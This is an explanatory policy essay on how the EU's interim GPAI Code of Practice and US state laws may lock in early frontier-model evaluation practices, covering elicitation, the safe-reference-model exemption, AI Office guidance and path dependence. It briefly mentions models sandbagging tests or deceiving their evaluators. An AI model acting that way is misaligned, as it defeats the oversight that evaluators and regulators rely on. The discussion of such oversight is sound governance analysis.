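# How interim safety codes for frontier AI can lock in their first evaluation practices

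## Interim safety codes and the model evaluations they require

An interim safety code is a set of commitments that AI developers follow, and that regulators check, until a formal technical standard or permanent rule replaces it. Such codes now cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. The main example is the safety and security chapter of the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code), published on 10 July 2025.

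These codes exist because legal duties to evaluate AI models took effect before there were agreed methods for doing so. In EU product law, legislators usually state a broad requirement, and standards bodies then work out the technical detail that companies follow. For AI, that detail came late. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the EU AI Act, postponed the main duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027 and August 2028, citing the missing standards as one reason. But providers of the most capable general-purpose models (the companies that develop a model and put it on the market) have had a legal duty to evaluate them since August 2025, and the Code fills the gap left by the lack of an agreed standard.

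The code's drafters had to codify evaluation practice when it was only a few years old. Some of what they wrote will stay right for a long time, but some of it records what a handful of companies and institutes happened to be doing in 2024 and 2025. As companies build procedures around both kinds of provision and regulators learn to check them, both become hard to change, so the provisions that last may not be the ones that deserve to.

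### The duties in the AI Act and the Code that serves them

*Article 53* of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires all providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. *Article 55* adds four duties for providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act ties to capabilities at or near the frontier and to large effects on the EU market. These providers must also evaluate their models, assess and mitigate the systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against theft and tampering.

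Providers must evaluate models under "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". These requirements are in tension, because a standardised protocol has to stay the same for people to compare results across models and years, while the state of the art keeps changing. This caused almost no difficulty in 2025, when there were so few standardised protocols to follow, but it will cause more as protocols become established.

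The interim code comes from Article 56 of the EU AI Act, under which the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models, encourages and facilitates the writing of codes of practice. Thirteen independent experts led the work, which began in July 2024 and drew over 1,600 written submissions by the Commission's count. They finished ten weeks after the deadline of 2 May 2025. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the experts in charge of the safety chapter explained that they wrote it on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under the systemic-risk duties. A code for 15 companies with their own evaluation teams can rely on expert judgement in a way that a code for several hundred could not.

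Signing is voluntary, and according to the Commission, the Code adds no duties to those in the Act. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta has not signed, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) mostly does not name particular tests. Signatories recognise that they will often have to adopt "at least the state of the art", unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out systemic risk.

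### Reliance on the Code is weaker than presumption of conformity

Article 55(2) gives providers three ways to show compliance, which differ in legal force. A provider may rely on a code of practice until a harmonised standard (a European technical standard written at the Commission's request) is published. A provider that complies with a harmonised standard enjoys a presumption of conformity, to the extent that the standard covers the relevant duty. A provider that does neither must show the Commission some other adequate means of compliance. Article 53(4) sets out the same scheme for the basic duties.

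The Code carries no presumption of conformity, though summaries of the Act often say it does. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 40*, the presumption attaches to standards whose references have appeared in the EU's Official Journal, and the EU AI Act's *Recital 117* adds that the AI Office should first have found the standard suitable. The European Parliament and Council made this explicit in 2026, when they wrote in a recital that codes of practice "do not grant a presumption of conformity". They could have granted one, as the Act does for its other substitute for missing standards, the "common specifications" that the Commission can adopt itself. *Article 41*, in the European Commission's version, gives a presumption to whoever follows those.

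Suppose the Commission suspects that a provider did not test its model rigorously enough for biological risks, even though the provider followed the agreed text. If that text is a harmonised standard that covers the evaluation duty, the provider is presumed to conform, and the Commission has to show otherwise. The Code creates no such presumption, so the provider offers its adherence as evidence, and the Commission weighs it along with everything else it knows.

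In practice the difference is smaller than this suggests. The European Commission has announced that for signatories it will focus enforcement on whether they adhere to the Code, so a signatory that does so can expect few questions about whether the Code's requirements are sufficient. The Code also affects companies that refused to sign it. A provider that has not signed must report its own measures and explain why they suffice, and the Commission suggests a gap analysis that compares them with the measures in the Code. Such a provider may also face more requests for information and for access to its models. Meta is therefore free to use other methods, but the easiest way to defend them is to describe how they differ from the Code's. The Code thus serves as a benchmark for the whole industry, a larger role than its formal standing would suggest.

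The EU AI Act originally gave the Commission a way to raise that standing. Article 56(6) let it approve a code by implementing act and give it "general validity" within the Union. The 2026 amendment deleted this power. The Commission now assesses whether a code covers the duties, taking utmost account of the opinion of the European AI Board, where the member states sit, and publishes the result. Articles 53 and 55 still refer to an "approved" code, although no approval procedure remains. A recital in the amending law addresses this by stating that providers should be able to rely on codes that the Commission has assessed as adequate. (The recital cites Article 54(2), but the correct reference must be 55(2).) The Commission had already found the Code adequate in August 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulatory changes.

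### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained its powers to enforce them on 2 August 2026. The grace period for models that were on the market before August 2025 ends on 2 August 2027. The AI Office promised that, during the first year, it would treat signatories as acting in good faith even if they had not yet implemented every commitment.

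The European Commission can now demand information, demand access to a model to evaluate it, require measures against a risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Article 101 of the EU AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the AI Office describes the "technical compliance dialogue" as its tool of first choice. In these dialogues, its staff and a provider go through how the provider assesses and mitigates risk. The Office has held them since 2025 and intends to intensify them.

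Conversations of this kind settle what the Code means in practice. If the AI Office tells one provider that a test setup is good enough, that provider has good reason to keep it and competitors have a reason to copy it, even though the Code's text hasn't changed. Chloé Touzet of the advocacy group SaferAI told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years. Touzet was campaigning for early use of the enforcement powers, so the forecast calls for some caution, but the AI Office's staffing figures lend it support. Soares reports 34 people in the regulation and compliance team and 38 in the AI safety team, and teams that small will tend to reuse their first interpretation of the Code.

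### What a model evaluation measures

A model evaluation tests what a model can do, tends to do or can be made to do, to help evaluators judge its risk. Under the Code, the term covers a range of methods, which differ greatly in cost and in how closely they approximate the harm people worry about.

The easiest evaluation to run is a question set. Evaluators might give a model 200 multiple-choice questions about why a virus culture failed, and compare its score with that of trained virologists. Anyone can repeat the test on the next model in an afternoon. However, it measures only knowledge, not whether that knowledge would help someone working in a lab.

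In an agent task, evaluators give the model control of a computer on a closed practice network, tell it to obtain a file from another machine, and record whether it succeeds and how long it takes. This is much closer to a real cyberattack, but it is also harder to standardise because the result depends on the model's tools and on how closely the practice network resembles a defended one.

A human uplift study measures how much a model adds to a person's abilities. Researchers might randomly split 100 people without laboratory training into two equal groups and have both attempt the same harmless procedure. One group can use the model and the internet, and the other can use only the internet. If 30 of 50 people succeed with the model and 20 of 50 succeed without it, the model has raised the success rate by 20 percentage points. Of the available evaluations, this one most directly addresses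 how much a model would help novices misuse it. But these studies are expensive and take months, so the developer may have released a successor before the results are in.

With any of these methods the score belongs to a model *and* a setup. Elicitation is the work of drawing out a model's full ability, and it can change a result more than a change of model does. The number of attempts gives a simple case. If a model succeeds at a task with probability *p* on each independent try, the probability that at least one of *k* tries succeeds is

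1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Evaluators call this measure pass@*k*. A model that succeeds 20% of the time on one try succeeds 67% of the time on five and about 99% of the time on twenty. If a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that passes 50%, this model falls below the threshold with one try and well above it with five or twenty, yet the number of tries may be reported only in an appendix. The right *k* depends on the threat. Success over twenty tries is relevant when an attacker can make that many attempts, check each one and discard the failures, but not when the attacker has only one chance.

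Besides the number of tries, evaluators can vary how long the model reasons, give it software tools, wrap it in a program that breaks the task into steps (scaffolding), or train it further on similar tasks (fine-tuning). According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the Code requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, strong enough to match both the people who might misuse the model and the way the provider expects customers to use it. Signatories must also minimise the chance that the model deceives its testers. In its review of eight developers, the institute found some reporting of this kind, including flexible limits on the text a model could produce in cyber tests, and pass@5 results in tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

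Low scores are much harder to interpret than high ones. A model that breaks into a practice network clearly has the ability to do so, but a model that fails may lack the ability, or the evaluators may have had too little time, access or skill to bring it out. A code that names only the test therefore leaves much of the evaluation unspecified. Also specifying how evaluators should draw out a model's abilities makes results comparable, but a setup that brought out the full abilities of 2025 models may badly understate those of later models that can use tools and computing time it doesn't provide.

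### The American counterparts

The United States has no equivalent of the Code, but two states have passed statutes. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks and to comply with it. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, has similar requirements and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

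Neither statute prescribes a particular evaluation. Each developer writes down its own methods, and the state can hold it to them. Early practice can become fixed here too, but in company documents, which borrow from one another and from the EU's Code. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has published a template for these documents, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which draws primarily on the Code's safety chapter and secondarily on SB 53 and developers' existing policies. METR warns that it does not believe the example to be state of the art. Templates tend to be copied without their warnings, and a phrase that the Code's drafters chose in a hurry may well end up in a framework published to satisfy California. When the Code came out, analysts at Georgetown University's CSET suggested that its safety chapter might indicate the norms that would shape expectations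 worldwide.

At the federal level, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, have an outside auditor or evaluator check it again, and have an independent board committee oversee the whole process. The accord creates no regulatory requirements, though according to its text, codifying the measures may eventually make sense.

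The accord also had no deadlines until 3 December 2026, when the companies and the administration agreed on some. According to Stan (2026), in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*, the internal teams and the auditors must be in place by the end of the year, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies are to have "minimum internal standards for internal controls" by 31 January 2027, according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That gives them less than two months from the date of the agreement. If Congress ever codifies the accord, those standards will be an existing text it can work from.

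### Lock-in, ossification and weakening

Lock-in occurs when a provision persists because it is hard to change, whether or not it is still the best one available. One source of lock-in in the Code is that it is voluntary. If the AI Office updates the text, the European Commission will invite the signatories to sign the new version, and any signatory may withdraw at any time. A stricter update therefore risks losing some signatories. Lock-in also has benefits, because stable requirements help companies plan and let evaluators compare results from year to year. It becomes ossification when a requirement persists after it has stopped serving its purpose.

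A provision's age is weak evidence of its quality, because a clause may last either because it is sound or because it is hard to replace. A duty to record the exact conditions of every test is a plausible example of a sound clause, since evaluators will need that record whatever methods they come to use. A clause that names one question set could become hard to replace. If every new model scored close to 100% within two years, the test would no longer separate dangerous models from harmless ones, but it could remain in the code because each company's software already runs it and a replacement would need everyone's consent. Reviewers can tell the two kinds of clause apart by asking whether people drafting from scratch today, with no earlier investment to protect, would write the clause again.

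Revision can also weaken a requirement. For example, drafters might replace an outdated question set with "an evaluation that the provider considers suitable". This wording will never go out of date, but it lets a provider that wants a low score choose a test, or a level of elicitation, that produces one. Drafters can check for this problem by asking whether evaluators who follow the new wording would still catch every dangerous model that they would have caught under the old wording when it still worked. Drafters who worry only about clauses getting stuck will tend to write weak ones, because the clauses that are easiest to revise usually require little of anyone.

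Actual revisions can be harder to classify. When the EU's legislators removed the Commission's power to give a code general validity, they took away a way to strengthen the Code. They also made the Code easier to improve, because the Commission would probably have had to amend the act granting general validity whenever the text changed. The legislators explained the change more modestly, saying that codes of practice have limited legal effect, so approving them by implementing act was not strictly necessary.

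## Sort the clauses into fixed and movable

Reviewers of an interim code first need to know which duties can change without a new version. A movable clause refers to something outside the text, such as current research, so companies' duties can change while the wording stays the same. Under a fixed clause, their duties stay the same until the AI Office reissues the text and the companies sign again.

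The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the Code's safety chapter in full. The chapter has ten commitments, each divided into measures, and four appendices with the details. Its provisions on evaluation fall into five kinds.

| Kind of provision | Example | What has to happen for it to change | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving reference | "At least state-of-the-art" evaluations and elicitation (Measure 3.2, Appendix 3.2) | Someone develops a better method, and companies or the AI Office recognise it as better | Researchers, evaluators, providers, the AI Office |
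| Fixed number | 20 business days for evaluators to work (Appendix 3.4); at most 30 for delaying publication (Measure 3.5) | A revision of the text, although both numbers allow exceptions | The AI Office together with the signatories |
| Closed list | The four specified systemic risks (Appendix 1.4) | A revision, although a company can assess further risks | The AI Office together with the signatories |
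| Illustrative list | The evaluation methods named in Measure 3.2 | Nothing, since companies may already use other methods | Each provider |
| Baseline tied to a date | Models marketed before the chapter's publication, as a yardstick for safety (Appendix 2.1) | A revision to move the date; evidence of unacceptable risk to disqualify a particular model | The AI Office and signatories for the date; the provider or the AI Office for a particular model |

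Revisions start with the AI Office. Under Article 56(8) of the AI Act, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, the Office encourages and facilitates the review and adaptation of codes, particularly as standards emerge, but it needs the companies to sign the revised code.

A single word often determines whether a clause is fixed or movable. According to the glossary, "including" introduces a minimum. The glossary doesn't define "such as" or "examples", which in ordinary usage introduce illustrations. Appendix 3.4 requires companies to give evaluation teams adequate access to the model, "including, as appropriate," access to its activations, the internal signals it computes while producing an answer. A company therefore needs a reason to withhold activations, which it wouldn't need if the clause used "such as" instead.

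### Moving references

Measure 3.2 requires "at least state-of-the-art model evaluations", and Appendix 3.2 sets the same level for elicitation. The glossary places the state of the art at the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond "best practice", which means the methods that providers of these models accept as the best at the time. A university group can therefore advance the state of the art by publishing a better way to detect sandbagging (a model's deliberate underperformance in a test), but best practice doesn't change until the providers accept the new method. There are only 5 to 15 providers, so a few that find the method expensive could delay its acceptance for a long time. Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, compared the third draft of the chapter with what leading AI companies already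 promised or did voluntarily, so their report is a useful record of where best practice started.

Many measures require only what is "appropriate". Companies can meet that standard with best practice, the state of the art or something newer, as long as it is suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating the risk. These clauses will probably move more slowly than state-of-the-art clauses, because best practice will often be enough.

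Appendix 3.2 requires evaluators to match the elicitation of likely misusers and customers, so the standard rises as those groups' methods improve. If criminals start to run models for days at a time with better software around them, evaluators must do the same, even if nobody has published a new evaluation method. This is probably among the chapter's most durable provisions, though it depends on evaluators knowing what criminals can do.

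The provider first decides what counts as state of the art. Measure 10.1 requires it to keep a justification for its choice, which the AI Office can ask to see and may dispute. The standard in Appendix 3 does not have to be applied to the lighter evaluations that providers run during development, at trigger points they set themselves. Better methods may therefore reach the full pre-release assessment well before they reach the checks during training.

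### Numbers and lists

The period of 20 business days is less fixed than it looks. The duty is to give evaluators enough time to design, run and analyse their tests competently, and the Code gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of a period that suits most risks and methods. The example was ambitious compared with the access given for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week to evaluate, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. If models take on tasks that last weeks, 20 days may become too short, but a company that grants exactly 20 will still be able to cite the Code in its defence. That defence would be incomplete, because the Code's general objectives, reproduced in Zacherl (2025), *Code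 of Practice*, state that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

Companies may not retaliate against outside researchers who study a model after its release, as long as the researchers meet certain conditions, including following the company's disclosure procedure. That procedure can't delay publication for more than 30 business days after the company learns of the findings, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for instance because publication would materially increase the risk. A company can promise a shorter limit, such as 10 days, at any time, but the AI Office would have to revise the Code to shorten it for everyone.

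Some of the code's minimums can be raised on request. Measure 7.3 requires companies to report at least five random samples of a model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five may be plenty for a multiple-choice test and far too few for an agent that behaves differently on every run, but companies must supply more if the AI Office asks.

A number can also stay the same while its meaning changes. For security, the glossary describes non-state attackers as roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation. If AI tools let a small gang do the same work for €100,000, €1 million would buy a much stronger attack than ten professionals could mount in 2025. A company would have to decide whether to base its defenses on the ten professionals as they were in 2025 or on the €1 million budget, and the first would be cheaper.

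Appendix 1.4 names four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Companies can't drop any of these, and they must also look for others across five broad types of risk, ranging from risks to public health to risks to society as a whole. For the four named risks, a company has to define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do. For any other risk, it may use different criteria if such tiers are unsuitable. Companies will therefore build most of their tests and thresholds around the four, and coverage of a fifth will depend on each company recognising it.

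This list will be hard to reopen. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) describes considerable tension during the negotiations over whether systemic risk should centre on extreme dangers or extend equally to risks such as those to fundamental rights. Fundamental rights ended up with a brief mention under harmful manipulation. Proposing a fifth risk would reopen that dispute. The AI Office can make companies consider a fifth risk without changing the list, because companies must take into account relevant information from the Office when they compile their own lists of risks. However, the companies still decide whether that risk is systemic.

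The methods in Measure 3.2 are only examples. Besides the question sets, agent tasks and uplift studies described above, they include red-teaming (attempts to make a model misbehave), simulations, and "model organisms", which are models deliberately given a dangerous trait so that researchers can study it. A company may use none of these if it has something better, but it must do some open-ended testing, which the measure requires in a separate sentence. Lists of examples become fixed in practice when outsiders use them as checklists. In its review of eight developers, the Future of Life Institute summarised the elicitation examples in Appendix 3.2 and used the same names, such as "adapting test-time compute", to report what companies had done. A company with a better technique that isn't among the examples may find it harder to get credit for it.

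### The safe reference model

Appendix 2 lets a company skip some duties for a model that is no more dangerous than an existing one, the "safe reference model". To serve as a reference for a given risk, a model must either have reached the market before the chapter was published on 10 July 2025 or have completed the full risk assessment, with an acceptable result and a report to the AI Office. The company must also know enough about the reference model's design, capabilities and safeguards, and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

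Because of the date, a generation of models does not need an assessment under the Code. In their statement on the day of publication, the experts in charge of the chapter named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models on the EU market. All three meet the condition on timing. The reference model can also be a competitor's, provided that the company has sufficient visibility into it. Under the Code, sufficient visibility is presumed if the company has everything a full assessment would need, including the model's parameters.

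A new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" if it passes three tests:

- The company foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on light-weight benchmarks of general and risk-specific capabilities. These benchmarks must themselves be at least state of the art. The company may disregard minor increases in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
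- The company knows of no other difference, and has no other reasonable grounds, that would suggest a material increase in risk.

For that risk, the company then need not appoint independent external evaluators before release or give outside researchers free access to the model afterwards. It need not publish a summary of its report on the model, and if the model passes for every identified risk, it need not update the report every six months. But the company still has to run its own evaluations and decide whether the risks are acceptable. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the exemption as one for models "already proven comparably safe". That is too generous, because the tests depend on what the company foresees, knows and measures, and no outsider has to confirm the result.

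Flagship models will rarely qualify, since companies build them to score higher than their predecessors. The exemption mostly helps smaller and cheaper models, for which the 2025 baseline could matter for years. A cheap model that matches o3 in 2028 may have many more users than o3 did, and attackers may have better software to run it with. If the company or the AI Office concludes that such changes make the old model's risks unacceptable, the old model stops being a valid reference. The company then has six months to find another reference or do everything it skipped.

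### Whether small increases can add up

Because the Code allows minor increases, a company might release a series of models, each slightly more capable than the last and each exempt because of its predecessor. It could do this only if an exempted model can itself become a reference model.

A model released after July 2025 can become a reference model only if it has "completed the full systemic risk assessment and mitigation process". A company could argue that a model exempted from external evaluation under Appendix 3.5 meets this condition, because the company did everything it was required to do. The stricter reading, that an exempted model does not qualify, fits the text better, though no sentence rules out the permissive one. When a reference model loses its status, Appendix 2.2 requires the company to complete the "previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full process, which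 suggests that a model with exempted parts has not completed it. The Code's recitals also call for interpretation in light of its purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risk.

Suppose a company measures biological risk with a benchmark scored out of 100 and treats a rise of up to 2 points as minor. Model A came out before July 2025 and scores 50. Each of its five successors scores 2 points more than the model before it.

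| Model | Score | Permissive reading | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 52 | 2 above A: exempt | 2 above A: exempt |
| C | 54 | 2 above B: exempt | 4 above A: external evaluation |
| D | 56 | 2 above C: exempt | 2 above C: exempt |
| E | 58 | 2 above D: exempt | 4 above C: external evaluation |
| F | 60 | 2 above E: exempt | 2 above E: exempt |

On the permissive reading, the score rises by 10 points over five models and no external evaluator has to test any of them. On the strict reading, B can't be a reference, so the company has to compare C with A, and C fails the comparison. External evaluators then test C, which becomes the new reference if its risks are acceptable, and the same happens with E. The baseline still rises, but only when a model has had the full assessment, and no exempt model is more than 2 points above its reference.

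Even under the permissive reading, the risk can't grow without limit, because the company must check every model against its own acceptance criteria, which don't shift with each release. If it has set a tier at 57 points, its own tests should show that E has reached that tier. But the company loses the independent check on those tests, which matters most when the tests are wrong.

Measurement error makes the comparison even less reliable. If the benchmark has 200 questions and a model answers half of them correctly, the standard error of its score is about 3.5 points. The standard error of the difference between two such models is about 5 points, so a rise of 2 points would be too small to detect reliably. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the company would need about 9,800 questions (fewer if it compares the two models question by question). Appendix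 2.2 requires companies to allow for such errors with a "sufficiently wide safety margin", so an imprecise benchmark ought to make the exemption harder to get. A company could easily apply the rule backwards and treat every difference within the margin of error as no difference. The Commission's Joint Research Centre describes safety benchmarks as still in development, which is a reason to be strict about granting the exemption.

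The AI Office could settle the matter by stating in guidance that an exempted model can't serve as a reference. Adding a sentence to Appendix 2.1 would be more secure, but the Office couldn't do that without the signatories.

### How guidance fixes an open clause

A movable clause becomes fixed once everyone adopts the same interpretation of it. There are good reasons to want a shared interpretation. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, says providers have so much discretion that their biological evaluations differ in methods, baselines and reporting formats, which makes them hard to compare. It makes nine recommendations for improvement. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) also criticises the Code for giving too little guidance on turning its requirements into working risk management. Every answer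 to these complaints adds fixed content outside the Code's text. An answer from the AI Office carries particular weight because the signatories have agreed to read the chapter "in accordance with any AI Office guidance on the AI Act".

Access for external evaluators is one example. The Code requires it to be "adequate" but doesn't define a level. Charnock and colleagues propose three. At the lowest, evaluators can query the model and read its outputs, but learn little else about it. The middle level adds substantial information about the model and limited access to its internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. At the highest, evaluators can inspect all the internals, fine-tune the model and see comprehensive documentation. To define these levels, they surveyed what companies had published about recent evaluations, then searched the research literature for more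 innovative methods. They believe the levels correspond to "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods in the Code's glossary.

Charnock and colleagues also warn that these standards may change over time. If the AI Office adopted the levels as guidance without that warning, "state of the art" would continue to mean limited access to a model's internals, as it did in January 2026. Even if secure tools made full access routine by 2028, a company could still offer the 2026 level and cite the guidance. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the lowest level might suit minor updates and low-risk models, but many of those could count as similarly safe and need no external evaluation at all. If companies used that level for other models because it is labelled "best practice", external evaluation would become weaker than Appendix 3 intends.

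The Commission has already published a checklist for part of Commitment 8, which covers who at a company is responsible for systemic risk. Under Measure 8.1, companies assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk management, managing the risks, supporting and monitoring that work, and providing assurance that it is adequate. The measure also describes an arrangement that is presumed to be sufficient, in which, among other things, a board committee oversees the risks and an executive who isn't in charge of research or products monitors them. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, adds priorities for implementation and a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1, based on its interpretation of the legal text and on best practices in other safety-critical industries. A company may still organise itself differently,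 but it now has two descriptions of a good arrangement to explain its choice against.

This probably does little harm. It will make sense to separate the person who monitors risk from the person who ships products however capable the models become, whereas the right level of access depends on techniques that change every year. The Commission can also replace a checklist without the signatories' agreement, so a bad checklist is easier to correct than a bad clause, but the same power lets it tighten or loosen the duty in practice.

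The AI Office is now working out who counts as an "adequately qualified" external evaluator. Under the Code, evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience with model evaluations, information security and a promise of confidentiality. In June 2026, the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop to help develop more detailed requirements, and the Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the workshop's report. The organisers looked for people with experience of high-quality evaluations or a record of influential work on AI governance. Established evaluators know the job best, but they also benefit if the requirements resemble their own qualifications, and a newcomer with a better method might not meet such requirements.

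Outside organisations also fill in the details of clauses. GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* interprets the duty to describe how a model should behave, and the framework template by METR (2025) includes a section on similarly safe or safer models. Enforcement does this too. On 24 August 2026, the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* already draws lessons from them about what the Office expects. Other companies can now prepare for those questions, whether or not they are the best ones to ask about the next model.

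Guidance sometimes loosens a clause. Under Measure 4.2, a company may proceed with a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. But some safety frameworks contain "marginal-risk" clauses, which let a company consider advancing its own models' capabilities because a competitor has deployed a potentially unsafe system. *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, from the digital policy project CADE, reports that the AI Office told signatories in July 2026 to use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. The Office presumably meant to restrict these clauses, but it also implied that they are sometimes acceptable, which Measure 4.2 doesn't mention.

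Regulators can make companies' choices easier to compare without prescribing them. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, proposes a public taxonomy of the decisions behind safety claims, such as what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. Companies would still make their own choices, but others would see them. Signatories must already justify to the AI Office why they consider a model's risks acceptable, and must keep a record of key decisions in case the Office asks for it. Martino Lena's claim that nothing currently compels providers to disclose these choices as decisions is therefore only partly true for signatories, though the public sees at most a summary. The taxonomy's headings would also become outdated, but they would do less damage than outdated tests because a company could still describe a new method under an old heading.

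## Estimate how hard each clause will be to change

A clause that can be changed may still stay the same for years if nobody finds it worthwhile to change it. Economists and political scientists have long studied why people keep using a technology or a rule after a better one appears. They call a process path-dependent when early events, including accidents, strongly influence its outcome. Their work identifies several sources of resistance to change, and reviewers can check a clause for each one.

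### Methods that improve with use

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models markets with increasing returns, where a technology gets better as more people adopt it. Chance events can settle such a market on a technology that isn't necessarily the best, and ordinary taxes and subsidies may then fail to shift it. An earlier working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), gives the example of an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may choose either side of the road. A few early choices, perhaps made because a dog ran into the road, can decide the side for everyone. Paying individual drivers to switch would then achieve very little.

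In the model, two groups of buyers arrive in random order and choose between technologies A and B. One group prefers A and the other prefers B, but all buyers also benefit from each earlier purchase of the technology they choose. Suppose the buyers who prefer B get a basic value *b* from B and a smaller value *a* from A, plus *s* for every earlier buyer. If *m* people have already bought A and *n* have bought B, these buyers give up their favourite and choose A once

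*m* − *n* > (*b* − *a*) / *s*

From then on both groups buy A, so its lead can only grow. If *b* − *a* is 10 and *s* is 2, a lead of six buyers is enough.

Evaluation methods also have increasing returns. A test becomes more useful as more people use it, because they find its faulty questions, write software for it and publish scores that others can compare with their own. With so few providers, a few early choices could determine which test everyone uses. However, the comparison with Arthur probably overstates the risk of lock-in, because his buyers choose only once, while a developer can choose again with every model.

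Setup costs also favour the existing test. Suppose a company's old test suite costs €50,000 to run on each model, and a replacement would cost €400,000 to build and €30,000 to run. The replacement saves €20,000 per model, so it pays for itself only after 20 models, though it may be worth building sooner if it measures something the old suite misses. The money already spent on the old suite doesn't affect this calculation. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, similarly argues that past investments in institutions matter because they keep producing benefits that a new arrangement would first have to match.

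### Skills are harder to convert than tools

David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, used similar reasoning to explain the typewriter keyboard. The typewriter's inventor, Christopher Sholes, arrived at something close to the QWERTY layout by trial and error while trying to stop the metal letter arms from jamming. At the start of the 1880s, the United States probably had no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines. By the mid-1890s, the industry was rapidly adopting QWERTY as the standard, even though engineers were removing the original reason for the layout.

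David's explanation is touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and used the QWERTY layout from the start. Typists learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices kept buying those machines because typists already knew the layout. Manufacturers of rival machines switched to QWERTY because they could change their keys more easily than typists could change their habits.

Reviewers should therefore find out which parts of an evaluation would be hardest to convert. Rewriting the software may be easier than replacing what people have learned. A developer's staff know how to draw out a model's abilities for a particular test, its executives know roughly what a given score means, and officials know what a good report looks like. David (1994), in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, compares the information channels and codes that organisations depend on to durable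 capital equipment. By that comparison, a reporting format that ten companies and the AI Office all understand is an asset that loses part of its value when a new format replaces it.

Audits could develop the way typing did. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a new service from AIUC and the accountants' body AICPA. It combines AIUC's AIUC-1 certification with SOC 2, an established examination of a company's controls, and includes technical tests of AI agents that auditors repeat every quarter. These tests can still go out of date, even though repeating them keeps the results current. If customers come to recognise one service, developers will buy it and auditors will train their staff to provide it. Developers and auditors will then each have a reason to wait for the other before changing.

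Desai, whose firm sells AI audits, also wants minimum qualifications for auditors and defined criteria for their work, because the White House accord leaves open who may carry out its independent assessments. Such rules would make it harder for a developer to hire a lenient auditor. But auditors would also have more to relearn whenever a method changed, and perhaps a qualification to renew.

### Waiting for others to move

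Sometimes nobody makes a change that would benefit everyone. Suppose ten developers use the same test, and each would be €400,000 better off if all ten switched to a new one. A developer that switches alone would be €200,000 worse off, because it could no longer compare its results with those of the other nine. Each developer does best by doing what the rest do, so the ten may stay with the old test indefinitely. Even a developer that expects the others to switch has a reason to go last, since those that go first bear most of the losses while results aren't comparable.

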